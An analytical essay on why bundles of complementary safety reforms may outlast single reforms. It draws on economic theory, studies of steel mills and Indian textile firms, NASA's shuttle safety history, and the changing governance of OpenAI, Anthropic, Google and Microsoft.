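A deadline for system cards does little good unless someone can delay a launch when the card is late. The deadline and the power to delay are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. Complementarity is the main reason to expect a bundle of safety reforms to outlast the same reforms adopted separately. But the theory also predicts that a bundle can collapse all at once, and some of the best evidence concerns practices that are profitable for companies.

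### What makes two reforms complements

The economists Milgrom and Roberts, in *Complementarities and Systems*, used complementarity to explain how Japan organised its economy after the Second World War. They define it with a condition called supermodularity. Write V(x) for the value of having a list of practices x. For any two lists x and y:

V(x ∪ y) + V(x ∩ y) ≥ V(x) + V(y)

Here x ∪ y contains everything that appears on either list, and x ∩ y contains only what appears on both. If x is just a testing team and y is just a veto, the condition becomes:

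V(both) + V(neither) ≥ V(team) + V(veto)

Subtracting V(veto) and V(neither) from each side gives:

V(both) − V(veto) ≥ V(team) − V(neither)

The inequality means that a testing team adds at least as much value to a company that already has a veto as to a company that has neither. If the two sides are equal, neither reform affects the other's value. The more the left side exceeds the right, the more strongly the reforms support each other.

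Some reforms reduce each other's value. Two teams that run the same tests are substitutes, because each finds little that the other has missed. They are useful as backups, since a company can lose one without much harm. But a company that loses its testers also loses most of the value of its veto.

Two reforms can be complements in one company but not in another. Porter and Siggelkow (2012), in *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, point out that standard models deal poorly with interactions that depend on context. For example, publishing test results may make testers more careful if outside experts read the reports. If lawyers edit the reports first, publication may instead make testers more guarded.

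### Why a pair can survive and then collapse

Suppose a testing team or a veto alone is worth 1 to a company, both together are worth 4, and having neither is worth 0. The condition holds because 4 + 0 is more than 1 + 1. Each reform also costs the company something to keep.

| Cost of each reform | Gain from one reform alone | Gain from both | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Both |
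| 1.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Both |
| 1.9 | 1 − 1.9 = −0.9 | 4 − 3.8 = 0.2 | Both |
| 2.1 | 1 − 2.1 = −1.1 | 4 − 4.2 = −0.2 | Neither |

If each reform costs 1.5, the company gains 1 by keeping both, but it would drop either reform if it had only that one. It would drop an isolated reform once the cost passed 1, but it keeps the pair until the cost passes 2 each. Above 2, the company does best by dropping both at once, so a small rise in cost from 1.9 to 2.1 takes it from two reforms to none.

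The pair is even harder to dismantle one reform at a time. If each reform costs 2.5, keeping both loses 1, but dropping only one loses 1.5, because the remaining reform is worth 1 and costs 2.5. A manager who can cut only one reform will therefore keep both until each costs more than 3, while a manager who can cut both will do so once each costs more than 2. A bundle should be fairly safe from routine budget cuts, and most at risk when a new chief executive or a reorganisation puts everything up for review.

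The pair is also hard to restore. If the cost falls to 1.5 again, a company with neither reform would lose 0.5 by restoring only one, so it has to restore both together. A brief rise in cost can therefore cause a lasting loss of both reforms, a form of path dependence.

A rise in the cost of one reform can lead the company to drop both. Suppose the testing team's cost rises to 2.6 while the veto still costs 1.5. Together they now cost 4.1 but are worth only 4. If the company drops the team, the veto is worth less than it costs, so the company drops it too, even though the veto itself has not changed.

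All these values measure what the reforms are worth to the company, because the company decides what to keep. A veto backed by good tests will probably stop more launches than one with no evidence behind it, and stopped launches cost money. If these extra stopped launches add 1.5 to the joint cost, the pair yields 4 − 3 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the company drops it even though each reform costs only 1.5 to run. If they add more than 2, the reforms are no longer complements for the company, however well they work together for the public. The most serious difficulty in applying the theory to safety is that a company may have more reason to drop a safety bundle the better it works.

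### Three reforms over five years

The cost example leaves out chance. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of removing a given reform each year.

| What lasts five years | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A single reform | 0.7⁵ = 0.168 | 0.17 |
| At least one of three independent reforms | 1 − (1 − 0.168)³ | 0.42 |
| All three independent reforms | 0.168³ | 0.005 |

Three reforms are much safer than one if safety needs any of them, and almost hopeless if it needs all of them.

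NASA once considered requiring three "keys" for each space shuttle launch, with one each for NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety body. A task force suggested this in 2002, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), part of the official inquiry into the loss of a second shuttle. Any key-holder could have stopped a launch, so the crew would have had some protection as long as one of them was still doing its job.

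A capability threshold, the testers who measure it and the officer who enforces it all need one another to work. A bundle of reforms with different functions is mostly like this, so its chance of surviving is closer to 0.005 than to 0.42, unless tying the reforms together makes each one less likely to be dropped.

That effect would have to be large. For a chain of three to last five years as often as a single reform does, the yearly chance of losing each link has to fall from 30% to about 11%, because 0.89³ is about 0.7. Complementarity could lower the risk that much, since removing a link now does the company more harm. The comparison also slightly understates the chain's value, because a single reform that survives without the others may achieve nothing.

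The calculation also assumes that the company decides about each reform separately. In practice, a fall in revenue or a new chief executive can threaten all three together. Suppose each year there is a 20% chance of an event that removes all three. In years without such an event, each reform has its own 12.5% chance of removal. A single reform still survives the year with probability 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, but the results for three reforms change.

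| Cause of removals | At least one of three lasts five years | All three last five years |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | 0.42 | 0.005 |
| Some shared events, some separate decisions | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Shared events only | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Events that remove all the reforms together make backups less useful, but they also make chains of dependent reforms less fragile. If every removal happens this way, three reforms last exactly as long as one. A company that wants its reforms to back each other up therefore has to give them separate budgets and bosses.

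The 30% yearly risk is invented, and the real risk probably isn't constant. *How long do policy changes matter* puts the half-life of a public policy at about 50 years, while a 30% yearly risk implies about two. It also reports that the risk is much lower after the first few decades. Nobody has comparable figures for safety reforms in AI companies, but if their risk also falls with age, support matters most in the early years.

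### Steel mills did better with whole systems

Researchers have measured how well bundles work more often than how long they last. Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1997), in *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, compared 36 steel finishing lines owned by 17 companies. They studied only one process so that the lines would be comparable, and gathered the data themselves by visiting 26 plants.

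Some lines combined work teams, incentive pay, flexible job assignments, employment security and training in several jobs. Others kept the traditional narrow jobs, strict work rules, hourly pay and close supervision. The lines with all the newer practices were substantially more productive. In an earlier version of the study, Ichniowski and colleagues reported that adopting the practices individually had no effect.

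The practices might support one another. A worker who knows a faster way to do a job may keep quiet if sharing it could put a colleague out of work, so employment security makes teams more useful. Flexible assignments achieve little if each worker has learned only one job.

However, companies chose their own practices, so the better-run plants may have adopted more of them and would have been more productive anyway. Comparing very similar production lines reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Ichniowski and Shaw treat the question of which plants adopt new practices as central to this kind of research.

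Few plants had whole systems of new practices, which is odd if those systems work so much better. Ichniowski and Shaw (1995) reasoned that similar production lines should gain similar amounts from them, so differences in adoption must come mostly from how hard it is to change. Managers have to find out about the new practices and overcome resistance from people with long experience of the old ones. The youngest plants were considerably more likely to adopt them. By the same reasoning, an AI company will probably find a safety bundle easiest to set up while it is young.

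Partial adoption was common. In *The Effects of Human Resource Management Systems on Economic Performance*, Ichniowski and Shaw (1999) studied 41 production lines in the United States and Japan. The Japanese lines shared a system of practices, while most US plants had only one or two of its features. Some of those plants may have been on the way to adopting more. But if isolated practices had no effect, many companies were keeping practices that did them little good, which we wouldn't expect from the cost example.

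### What Indian weaving plants kept

A randomised trial in India gives better evidence on how long practices last. *Do Management Interventions Last* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports on a 2017 return to 17 family-owned textile firms near Mumbai, where the researchers had begun the trial in 2008. The trial covered 28 plants and 38 management practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories.

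Before the intervention began, 93% of plants in the treatment group recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type of defect. None had a standard system for analysing the records and acting on them. A safety team without a veto would recognise this problem, since it can report risks but can't block a decision because of them.

The researchers randomly assigned firms to a treatment group and a control group. Consultants spent a month examining plants in both groups and recommending changes, then spent four more months in the treatment plants helping managers carry out the changes.

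| Share of the 38 practices in use | Before | 2011 | 2017 | Share of the gain lost by 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plants | 25% | 60% | 46% | 40% |
| Control plants | 28% | 40% | 32% | 66% |

The plants that had adopted more practices kept a larger share of their gains. Bloom and colleagues suggest complementarity as one possible reason, since part of a bundle may be less stable than the whole. For example, a firm can manage its stock scientifically only if it records all its yarn and checks its stock regularly.

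This is the most direct evidence that bundles last longer, but it is weak. Bloom and colleagues warn that the difference could be noise because there were so few plants. The control plants had gained fewer than five practices each on average (12 percentage points), so keeping one more practice each would have cut their loss from 66% to about 44%. The treatment plants also got four months of help, and practices may last longer when they are installed properly, whether or not they support one another.

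Every treatment plant dropped some practices after 2011 and kept others. Fourteen of the 38 practices survived at every plant that had adopted them. Most of the practices probably depended little on one another, so losing one did not make the rest useless.

The plants tended to keep practices with quick, visible benefits, such as recording defects by type, clearing out old stock and servicing machines before they broke down. They were most likely to drop displays of written procedures and some of the routines that needed managers' attention every day, such as meetings about defects. An AI company's review board also needs busy people's attention, and when it prevents a disaster, the benefit is hard to see.

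Between 2011 and 2017 the treatment plants dropped 16.7% of the practices, and the arrival of new plant managers accounted for 9.9 of those percentage points. Across the full set of plants, managers dropped another 3.6% of practices because directors had less time to spend on the plant. A new manager is a shared shock because one person's arrival can end many practices.

The changes still declined less than seven members of the research and consulting teams had predicted, on average. After allowing for where each plant started, the treatment plants' lead over the control plants was about 20 percentage points in both 2011 and 2017. The treated firms were also an estimated 35% or so more productive per worker, based on how many looms they ran per employee. They had copied many practices to other plants that the consultants never helped, and those plants had no net loss of practices after 2011.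 A practice that spreads through a company may depend less on any one manager.

### Reforms that found defenders

The weaving firms had little reason to fight the practices they dropped, but safety reforms more often have opponents. So did the laws that political scientist Eric Patashnik studied. In *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman (2008) describes those laws as reforms for the general public that had no powerful interest group behind them and often ran against politicians' incentives. Safety reforms in AI companies have a similar problem because they mostly protect outsiders.

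In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik examines taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading, the welfare state and government procurement. He argues that lasting reforms destroy the "policy subsystem", the network of agencies, legislators and interest groups that ran the old policy. When Congress deregulated air fares in 1978, it also arranged to abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled them. Once the board was gone, airlines that wanted protection from competition had no agency to ask for it.

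Other reforms did not last long. Congress repealed the 1988 Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act 16 months after passing it, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. Many of the older people it was meant to help objected to paying for it. The Center also reports Patashnik's finding that strong administration was not enough to save a reform. When President Johnson introduced Medicare itself in the 1960s, he was confident that older people would mobilise to protect their new benefits, according to Patashnik and Zelizer. Medicare has lasted, but it did not lead to similar coverage for other groups, as some of its sponsors had hoped it would.

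Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that his main lesson was that "the political battle doesn't end when laws are enacted". His cases don't directly compare bundles with single reforms, so they can't show that bundles last longer. But they suggest that the number of parts matters less than who would lose if the reform ended. A company could link a rule, a testing team and a veto, and still nobody outside would notice if all three disappeared. If customers rely on the test reports, the bundle has defenders outside the company.

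### NASA's reforms after Challenger

NASA's safety reforms after the 1986 Challenger accident were the closest of these cases to a safety bundle in an AI company. The Presidential Commission recommended a headquarters safety office with enough staff, direct authority over safety throughout the agency, and independence from the programmes it oversaw. NASA opened the office that July but did not give it direct authority. NASA's space centres kept their own safety organisations, funded mostly by the programmes they were supposed to check.

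On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had made many of the changes recommended after the Challenger accident, but that management had "undone" them over time.

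| Safeguard | What happened before the Columbia accident |
|---|---|
| Headquarters manages the shuttle programme | NASA returned control to the Johnson Space Center in 1996, as before Challenger |
| Headquarters has its own shuttle staff | Their number fell from 120 in 1993 to 12 in 2003 |
| NASA inspects contractors' work | NASA transferred many safety duties to a contractor and cut mandatory inspection points by more than half |
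| An independent office oversees safety | The office survived but never gained direct authority or control of safety funding |

Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme at headquarters, argued that the 1996 move would restore the flawed structure that had existed before Challenger. He resigned when NASA went ahead.

Budget pressure was a common cause of much of this. The shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. In 1994 the White House budget office insisted that NASA cover any overspending on the International Space Station from its budget for human space flight, and the shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget. NASA cut staff and inspections in response, and the same drive for efficiency encouraged it to move control away from headquarters. Some of the backsliding began earlier. In 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set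 out to save 3% to 5% of the shuttle budget each year, partly because of a perception that it had overreacted to Challenger.

NASA also had fewer checks than its organisation chart showed, because four of them depended on one person and so were no more secure than a single check. A safety official at Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, and had to provide an independent assessment of his own activities.

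NASA's case could mean that bundled reforms don't last, or that NASA never built a bundle. The board leans towards the second explanation, since it compares NASA with a US Navy programme that had the parts NASA lacked. The Navy began SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme, two months after losing the Thresher in 1963, and it was still running 40 years later. Managers could not relax a requirement without approval from both the organisation that set the technical rules and the one that checked compliance. The board found SUBSAFE "relatively immune to budget pressures". The Navy also used its past accidents extensively in safety training.

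SUBSAFE is good evidence that a well-connected bundle can last for decades. But the board was looking for successful programmes that NASA could learn from, so it did not examine well-connected programmes that had failed. Unlike an AI company, the Navy also doesn't risk losing customers to a rival when it keeps a submarine in port for more checks.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board treated its recommendations as a bundle, writing that little would improve unless NASA made the technical, organisational and cultural changes together. It also expected NASA's vigilance after the accident to fade ("That energy will inevitably dissipate over time"), so it wanted changes to the organisation as well as to the shuttle.

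### The case for single reforms

A company that waits until it can adopt a whole bundle may wait a long time. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Encouraging Teamwork Can Boost Manufacturing Productivity* reports that Kathryn Shaw, one of the economists who studied the steel lines, said long-established mills sometimes changed only when the company had "bottomed out" or a new owner took over. An AI company might likewise accept a full safety bundle only after a serious accident.

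Delay can cancel out a bundle's advantage. Suppose a single rule could start today and prevent one unit of harm a year, while a bundle would prevent three units a year but take two years to set up. The bundle would catch up only at the end of the third year, when each would have prevented three units. If the technology changes so quickly that both need replacing by then, the single rule is at least as good, and it probably costs less.

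A single reform is much easier to check than a bundle. Anyone can see whether a company published a system card on the day it released a model. To check a bundle of five reforms, an outsider has to look at each one and at whether they work together. Five reforms have ten possible links between pairs, and most of those links are inside the company.

Complicated safety systems can also become hard for insiders to manage. NASA listed 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. It had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. The board warned that extra layers of protection are not always the best choice, because they add complexity and can create new ways for an organisation to fail. Extra layers can also make people overconfident. Before both shuttle accidents, NASA's many panels and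 procedures encouraged people to believe that the system was safe.

Single reforms are also easier to correct. Links to other reforms protect a rule whether it is good or bad, and some early AI safety rules were guesses. If a company's testing schedule, staff bonuses and customer contracts all depend on a badly designed threshold, even people who want a better one will struggle to replace it.

The main argument against single reforms comes from the steel mills, where practices adopted alone had no measurable effect. But some reforms are more useful alone than others. A deadline for publishing test results gives outsiders information even if the company changes nothing else. A veto is nearly worthless without testers. In the cost example, a reform worth 2 by itself would survive a cost of 1.5.

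A company can also build a bundle gradually. Many directors of the Indian weaving firms were sceptical at first, so the consultants often began with the easiest changes in one part of a factory. When those changes brought improvements, the firms extended them and moved on to harder ones. An AI company could start with a reform that is worthwhile on its own, then choose each later reform partly for what it adds to the existing ones.

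## Packages of reforms at four AI companies

Nobody has tested safety reforms in AI companies with a randomised trial like the one in the Indian weaving firms. The nearest substitute is to compare OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which each adopted several reforms. If bundled reforms last longer, the reforms that others relied on should have outlasted those that no others relied on.

### OpenAI's board and five days in November

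OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a company that could take investment, put the nonprofit's board in charge of it, and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could make at most 100 times their money. If one of them invested $10 million and the stake earned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

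OpenAI's 2018 Charter gave the board a goal. It put OpenAI's duty to humanity first, and in it OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful rival with similar values that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

On paper, these three parts supported one another. The Charter set a rule, the board could dismiss an executive who ignored it, and the cap gave investors less reason to fight the board. But the board had no investigative staff of its own, and no outside body was actively enforcing the arrangement.

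On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, explaining that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within three days, Microsoft had announced that Altman and Greg Brockman would lead a new laboratory there (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, also signed. By November 22 Altman was back, and Adam D'Angelo was the only one of those directors still on the board.

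The board had full legal authority over OpenAI but could not make anyone work there. Microsoft had the computers and money to employ almost everyone, so the directors risked being left with a company that had almost no staff. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. They used an informal veto against the board, as employees had against Google's ethics council in 2019.

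The episode is an imperfect test of a safety reform. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about AI safety. The board published almost nothing, and it might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had blocked a dangerous model and published the test results.

### What the 2025 restructuring kept

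In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the company and leave the nonprofit mainly to run charitable projects. OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with two state attorneys general. The restructuring it completed in October kept the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company.

The profit cap is gone. Investors now hold ordinary shares, and the foundation owns 26% of the company. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have gained only after investors had made enormous profits, but now it gets richer whenever the company's value rises. That helps its charitable work but makes it harder for the foundation to stay detached. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the result was stronger than the earlier proposal. However, many of the foundation's directors also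 sit on the company's board, and she thinks "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

| Part | Function | Since | What it relied on | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | Authority to stop | 2019 | Staff and investors accepting the board's orders | Intact on paper |
| Charter | Rule | 2018 | A board willing to apply it | Weakened by disuse; OpenAI has never publicly applied the promise to help a rival |
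| Profit cap | Rule | 2019 | The nonprofit's claim on profits above the cap | Gone since 2025 |
| Preparedness Framework | Rule | 2023 | Staff to run tests, and the chief executive's decision | Weakened in 2025, applied in 2026 |
| Safety teams | Staff | Various | Computing power and access to executives | Weakened by repeated reorganisations |
| Safety and Security Committee | Authority to stop | 2024 | Information from management | Stronger than at the start |
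| System cards | Publication | By 2023 | Someone willing to delay a launch for them | In use, with disputes over their contents |
| Agreements with attorneys general | Outside enforcement | 2025 | Officials who keep watching | In force |

OpenAI now covers all five functions, at least nominally, which it didn't do when the board removed Altman. The newer parts also depend on one another more directly. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee can halt the release even if the model meets the framework's thresholds. But the profit cap is gone and the Charter has little visible influence, so the fuller package has mostly replaced the original one.

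### Anthropic's trust and the directors it chooses

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they began building their own governance structure when they started the company in 2021. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders thought this legal form was not enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors may consider the public's interests, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them.

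Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company but can elect some of its directors. The number they elect would grow in stages to a majority. An early version of the trust appeared in the company's first major investment documents in 2021, so investors knew about it from the start. DeepMind's founders had most of their bargaining power at a similar stage, but they spent the years after selling to Google trying to win independence.

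The trust can't order Anthropic to hold back a model. To stop a dangerous release, the trustees would have to go through several steps:

1. They learn of the danger. They may request information from Anthropic, though it may withhold some material, such as customers' confidential data.
2. They urge the directors to act, or replace directors who refuse.
3. The directors overrule the chief executive or find a new one.
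4. Management stops the release.

This could work for a dispute that lasts months, but it may be too slow when a launch is days away. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's share filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer even to the board on a release.

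The trust's majority has also been fragile. Its fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, joined on April 14, 2026, but another of its appointees, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. The trust had still not filled the empty seat in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Because of the vacancy, the trust went at least four months without the majority it was entitled to.

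The trustees have changed too. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained in October 2026, and one seat was empty. Anthropic credits two who left, Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, with helping to establish the trust's role in its governance. A third, Paul Christiano, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, which oversees the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Turnover can bring in useful expertise, but new trustees need time to understand a company that changes quickly.

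### Who can overrule the trust

The lawyers who designed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust linked its documents unusually tightly. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), the trust agreement, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and the main contracts between the trust and the company share one set of amendment procedures. This prevents anyone from quietly weakening the trust by changing a less protected document. Most changes need the trustees' consent.

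Under an exception that the lawyers call a "failsafe", a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' agreement. The required majority grows over time. Critics focused on this clause. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that stockholders might be able to override the trust, since the public had not seen the agreement that sets the terms.

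Anthropic published the agreement with its share filing of October 26, 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that outside investors, alone or as a group, can sue to enforce the trust only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case. Such a stake would cost roughly $100 billion or more at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected. The trustees, the company and the founders' voting vehicle can also enforce it, so most of the people with that right are insiders.

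Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a new share that offsets the trust's power. The seven founders jointly hold this single share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. The company created the share as it sold its stock to the public. It completed that sale on November 20, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

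The founders' share keeps investors from forcing Anthropic to put profit first, but makes the structure depend on seven people. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the group. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover of the board harder.

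The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees have a special class of share that lets them vote on a few matters. If this reading is right, Anthropic has given its staff a formal part in the kind of decision that OpenAI's staff forced in 2023. Employees might use their votes to protect the company from bad trustees, but they might also help overrule good trustees to protect the value of their own shares.

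| Part | Function | Since | What it relied on | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Rule | 2021 | Directors who choose to weigh the public interest | Intact |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Authority over directors | 2023 | Filled seats and information from the company | Intact on paper, now beside the founders' share |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff and authority to stop | 2023 | The policy's text and the chief executive's agreement | Intact |
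| Pause commitment | Rule | 2023 | Tests, and managers willing to apply it | Gone since February 2026 |
| Anonymous reporting channel | Information inside the company | By 2024 | Someone who acts on the reports | Kept in the 2026 rewrite |
| Yearly outside review of compliance | Information from an outsider | 2024 | Access to records | Kept in the 2026 rewrite |
| Risk Reports | Publication | 2026 | The officer, and in some cases the board and the trust | New |

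The officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether risks are acceptable, so the officer is not independent of management. The reporting channel partly makes up for this by letting employees flag possible violations anonymously. A separate board committee on safety and risk consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both chosen by the trust. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require such a committee at every AI start-up. Anthropic's committee links the trust to the company's safety work more directly than the election of directors does, though its members have other jobs and must rely on staff for evidence.

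### Google's weapons pledge and the people who applied it

Google's package came out of a staff protest against Project Maven, in which Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter opposing the project in spring 2018. That June, Google said it would let the contract lapse, and chief executive Sundar Pichai published the company's AI Principles. The principles set seven aims and listed four kinds of technology that Google would not build, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

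Within months of adopting its AI principles, Google built a review process around them. A responsible innovation team made the first assessment of a project, senior experts advised on harder cases, and a council of executives decided the hardest. For a while these reforms formed a bundle, because applying the principles took reviewers, and the reviewers relied on executives who could stop a project. But no one outside Google could enforce the decisions, and the executives on the council were also responsible for running the business.

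Google followed the process even when doing so cost it money. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications. Reuters reported that in 2020 Google's cloud business turned away a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because reviewers feared racial and gender bias.

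Google broke up the responsible innovation team in January 2024, as Wired reported, and moved most of its members to its trust and safety group. On February 4, 2025, it removed the entire list of banned technologies. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the executives who announced the new principles, wrote about a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, but did not mention the list's removal. The new principles still commit Google to human oversight and to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but these commitments leave management far more to interpret than the list did.

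| Part | Function | Since | What it relied on | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned technologies | Rule | 2018 | Reviewers to apply it | Gone since 2025 |
| General principles | Rule | 2018 | Reviewers to apply them | Weakened by broader wording |
| Responsible innovation team | Staff | 2018 | Access to projects and support from executives | Gone as a separate team since 2024 |
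| Executive council | Authority to stop | 2018 | Cases sent up by reviewers | Unclear after several reorganisations |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Rule | 2024 | Tests by Google DeepMind's staff | In place, with both gains and losses |
| Model cards | Publication | Before 2024 | Someone willing to delay a launch for them | In use, sometimes late or thin |

The reviewers were gone 13 months before Google deleted the pledge, which fits the theory that losing one part of a bundle makes the next easier to drop. But Google's trust and safety staff could have kept applying the pledge, and the company had a strong commercial reason to drop it. In 2022 Google won a share of the Pentagon's next big cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, so its defence business was growing well before it changed the pledge. Mahoney and Thelen's scheme helps explain why Google deleted such a precise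 pledge instead of reinterpreting it, but not why it did so in 2025.

### What survived Microsoft's cut of 2023

Microsoft set up Aether, an advisory committee of researchers and engineers, in 2017. Two years later it created an Office of Responsible AI to write company rules and review risky projects. The rules are in its Responsible AI Standard, which it revised and published in June 2022. Product teams must assess the likely effects of each AI system and refer to the office any use that could, for example, injure someone or deny them a job.

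These parts depend on each other in daily work. A product team can't complete its assessment without knowing how the office interprets the standard, and the office learns about many projects from the assessments. Microsoft also gave up sales the month it published the standard. It withdrew features of its face-recognition software that were supposed to detect people's emotions, age and gender, and restricted other features to approved customers.

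A different Microsoft team, Ethics and Society, helped designers apply the company's principles to its products. It had about 30 members in 2020. The newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022 and dismissed the rest in March 2023, while laying off 10,000 people across the company. An executive had told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft said it had been adding people to responsible AI work in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI.

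The office, the standard and the reviews of sensitive uses all remained after that cut. Microsoft's transparency reports of 2024 and 2025 describe all three as operating, and the 2024 report lists more than 400 people working on responsible AI, over half of them full time. These are the company's own figures, and they show little about how often a review stopped something managers wanted.

| Part | Function | Since | What it relied on | State in December 2026 |
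|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aether committee | Advice, with no authority to stop | 2017 | Leaders willing to listen | Unclear |
| Office of Responsible AI | Staff and authority to stop | 2019 | The standard, and cases from product teams | In place in mid-2025 |
| Responsible AI Standard | Rule | 2019 | The office to interpret it | In place in mid-2025 |
| Ethics and Society team | Staff | Before 2020 | Product teams that wanted its help | Gone since 2023 |
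| Transparency reports | Publication | 2024 | Data from the office | Published in 2024 and 2025 |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Rule | 2025 | Tests of the most capable models | Weakened in 2026, by Zhu's count |

This pattern is consistent with the claim that bundled reforms last longer. Microsoft could launch products without the Ethics and Society team's approval, so it could close the team without changing how anyone else worked. But abolishing the Office of Responsible AI would have left the company with a Responsible AI Standard that nobody could interpret.

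An oversight structure can survive and still be bypassed. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4. A joint board of the two companies was supposed to approve such models first. The board was in place and had its members, but Microsoft ran the test without its approval. The New York Times reported this in June 2024, and Microsoft denied it before confirming it.

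### Did Anthropic's package fail?

Anthropic had the fullest package of the four companies by early 2026, but it still dropped its most expensive promise, the pause commitment. Management proposed the change, and the board approved it after consulting the trust, as the policy required. The trust had no vote on the policy and had chosen at most three of the directors, because Narasimhan, another trust appointee, did not join the board until seven weeks later. To block the change, the trustees would have needed to persuade at least one director elected by stockholders.

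The other parts did little to protect the promise, the most important reform in the package, because they could work without it. The officer could still assess risks, employees could report violations, and the trust could elect directors. Dropping the promise barely weakened the rest of the package, whereas keeping it might have forced Anthropic to halt its main business. The promise and the other parts were therefore barely complements in Milgrom and Roberts's sense.

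The trust's documents had much stronger links than the policy did, and they survived a harder test when the company went public. A bundle should be most vulnerable at that point, because lawyers rewrite almost everything about who controls the company. The trust kept its right to choose a majority of the board, and the founders and their lawyers did not try to remove it, though they could have. The trust did have to accommodate the founders' share, which is an example of layering.

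Some evidence also suggests that the older parts of the package shaped what replaced the promise. The trust had to exist before it could approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on rivals' behaviour. The annual outside review also gave Anthropic some practice at letting a third party check its conduct before the trust gained the power to demand such reviews of Risk Reports. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic promised to make a serious effort to match any rival's better protections if the cost was comparable.

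This is far from proof. Karnofsky had his own reasons to favour Risk Reports and might have proposed them even at a company without a trust. Minutes or early drafts would show whether the trustees asked for their new role or were simply given it. Mowshowitz regards the trust as a good governance body but not a safety body, and it is not publicly known to have made Anthropic give up a launch.

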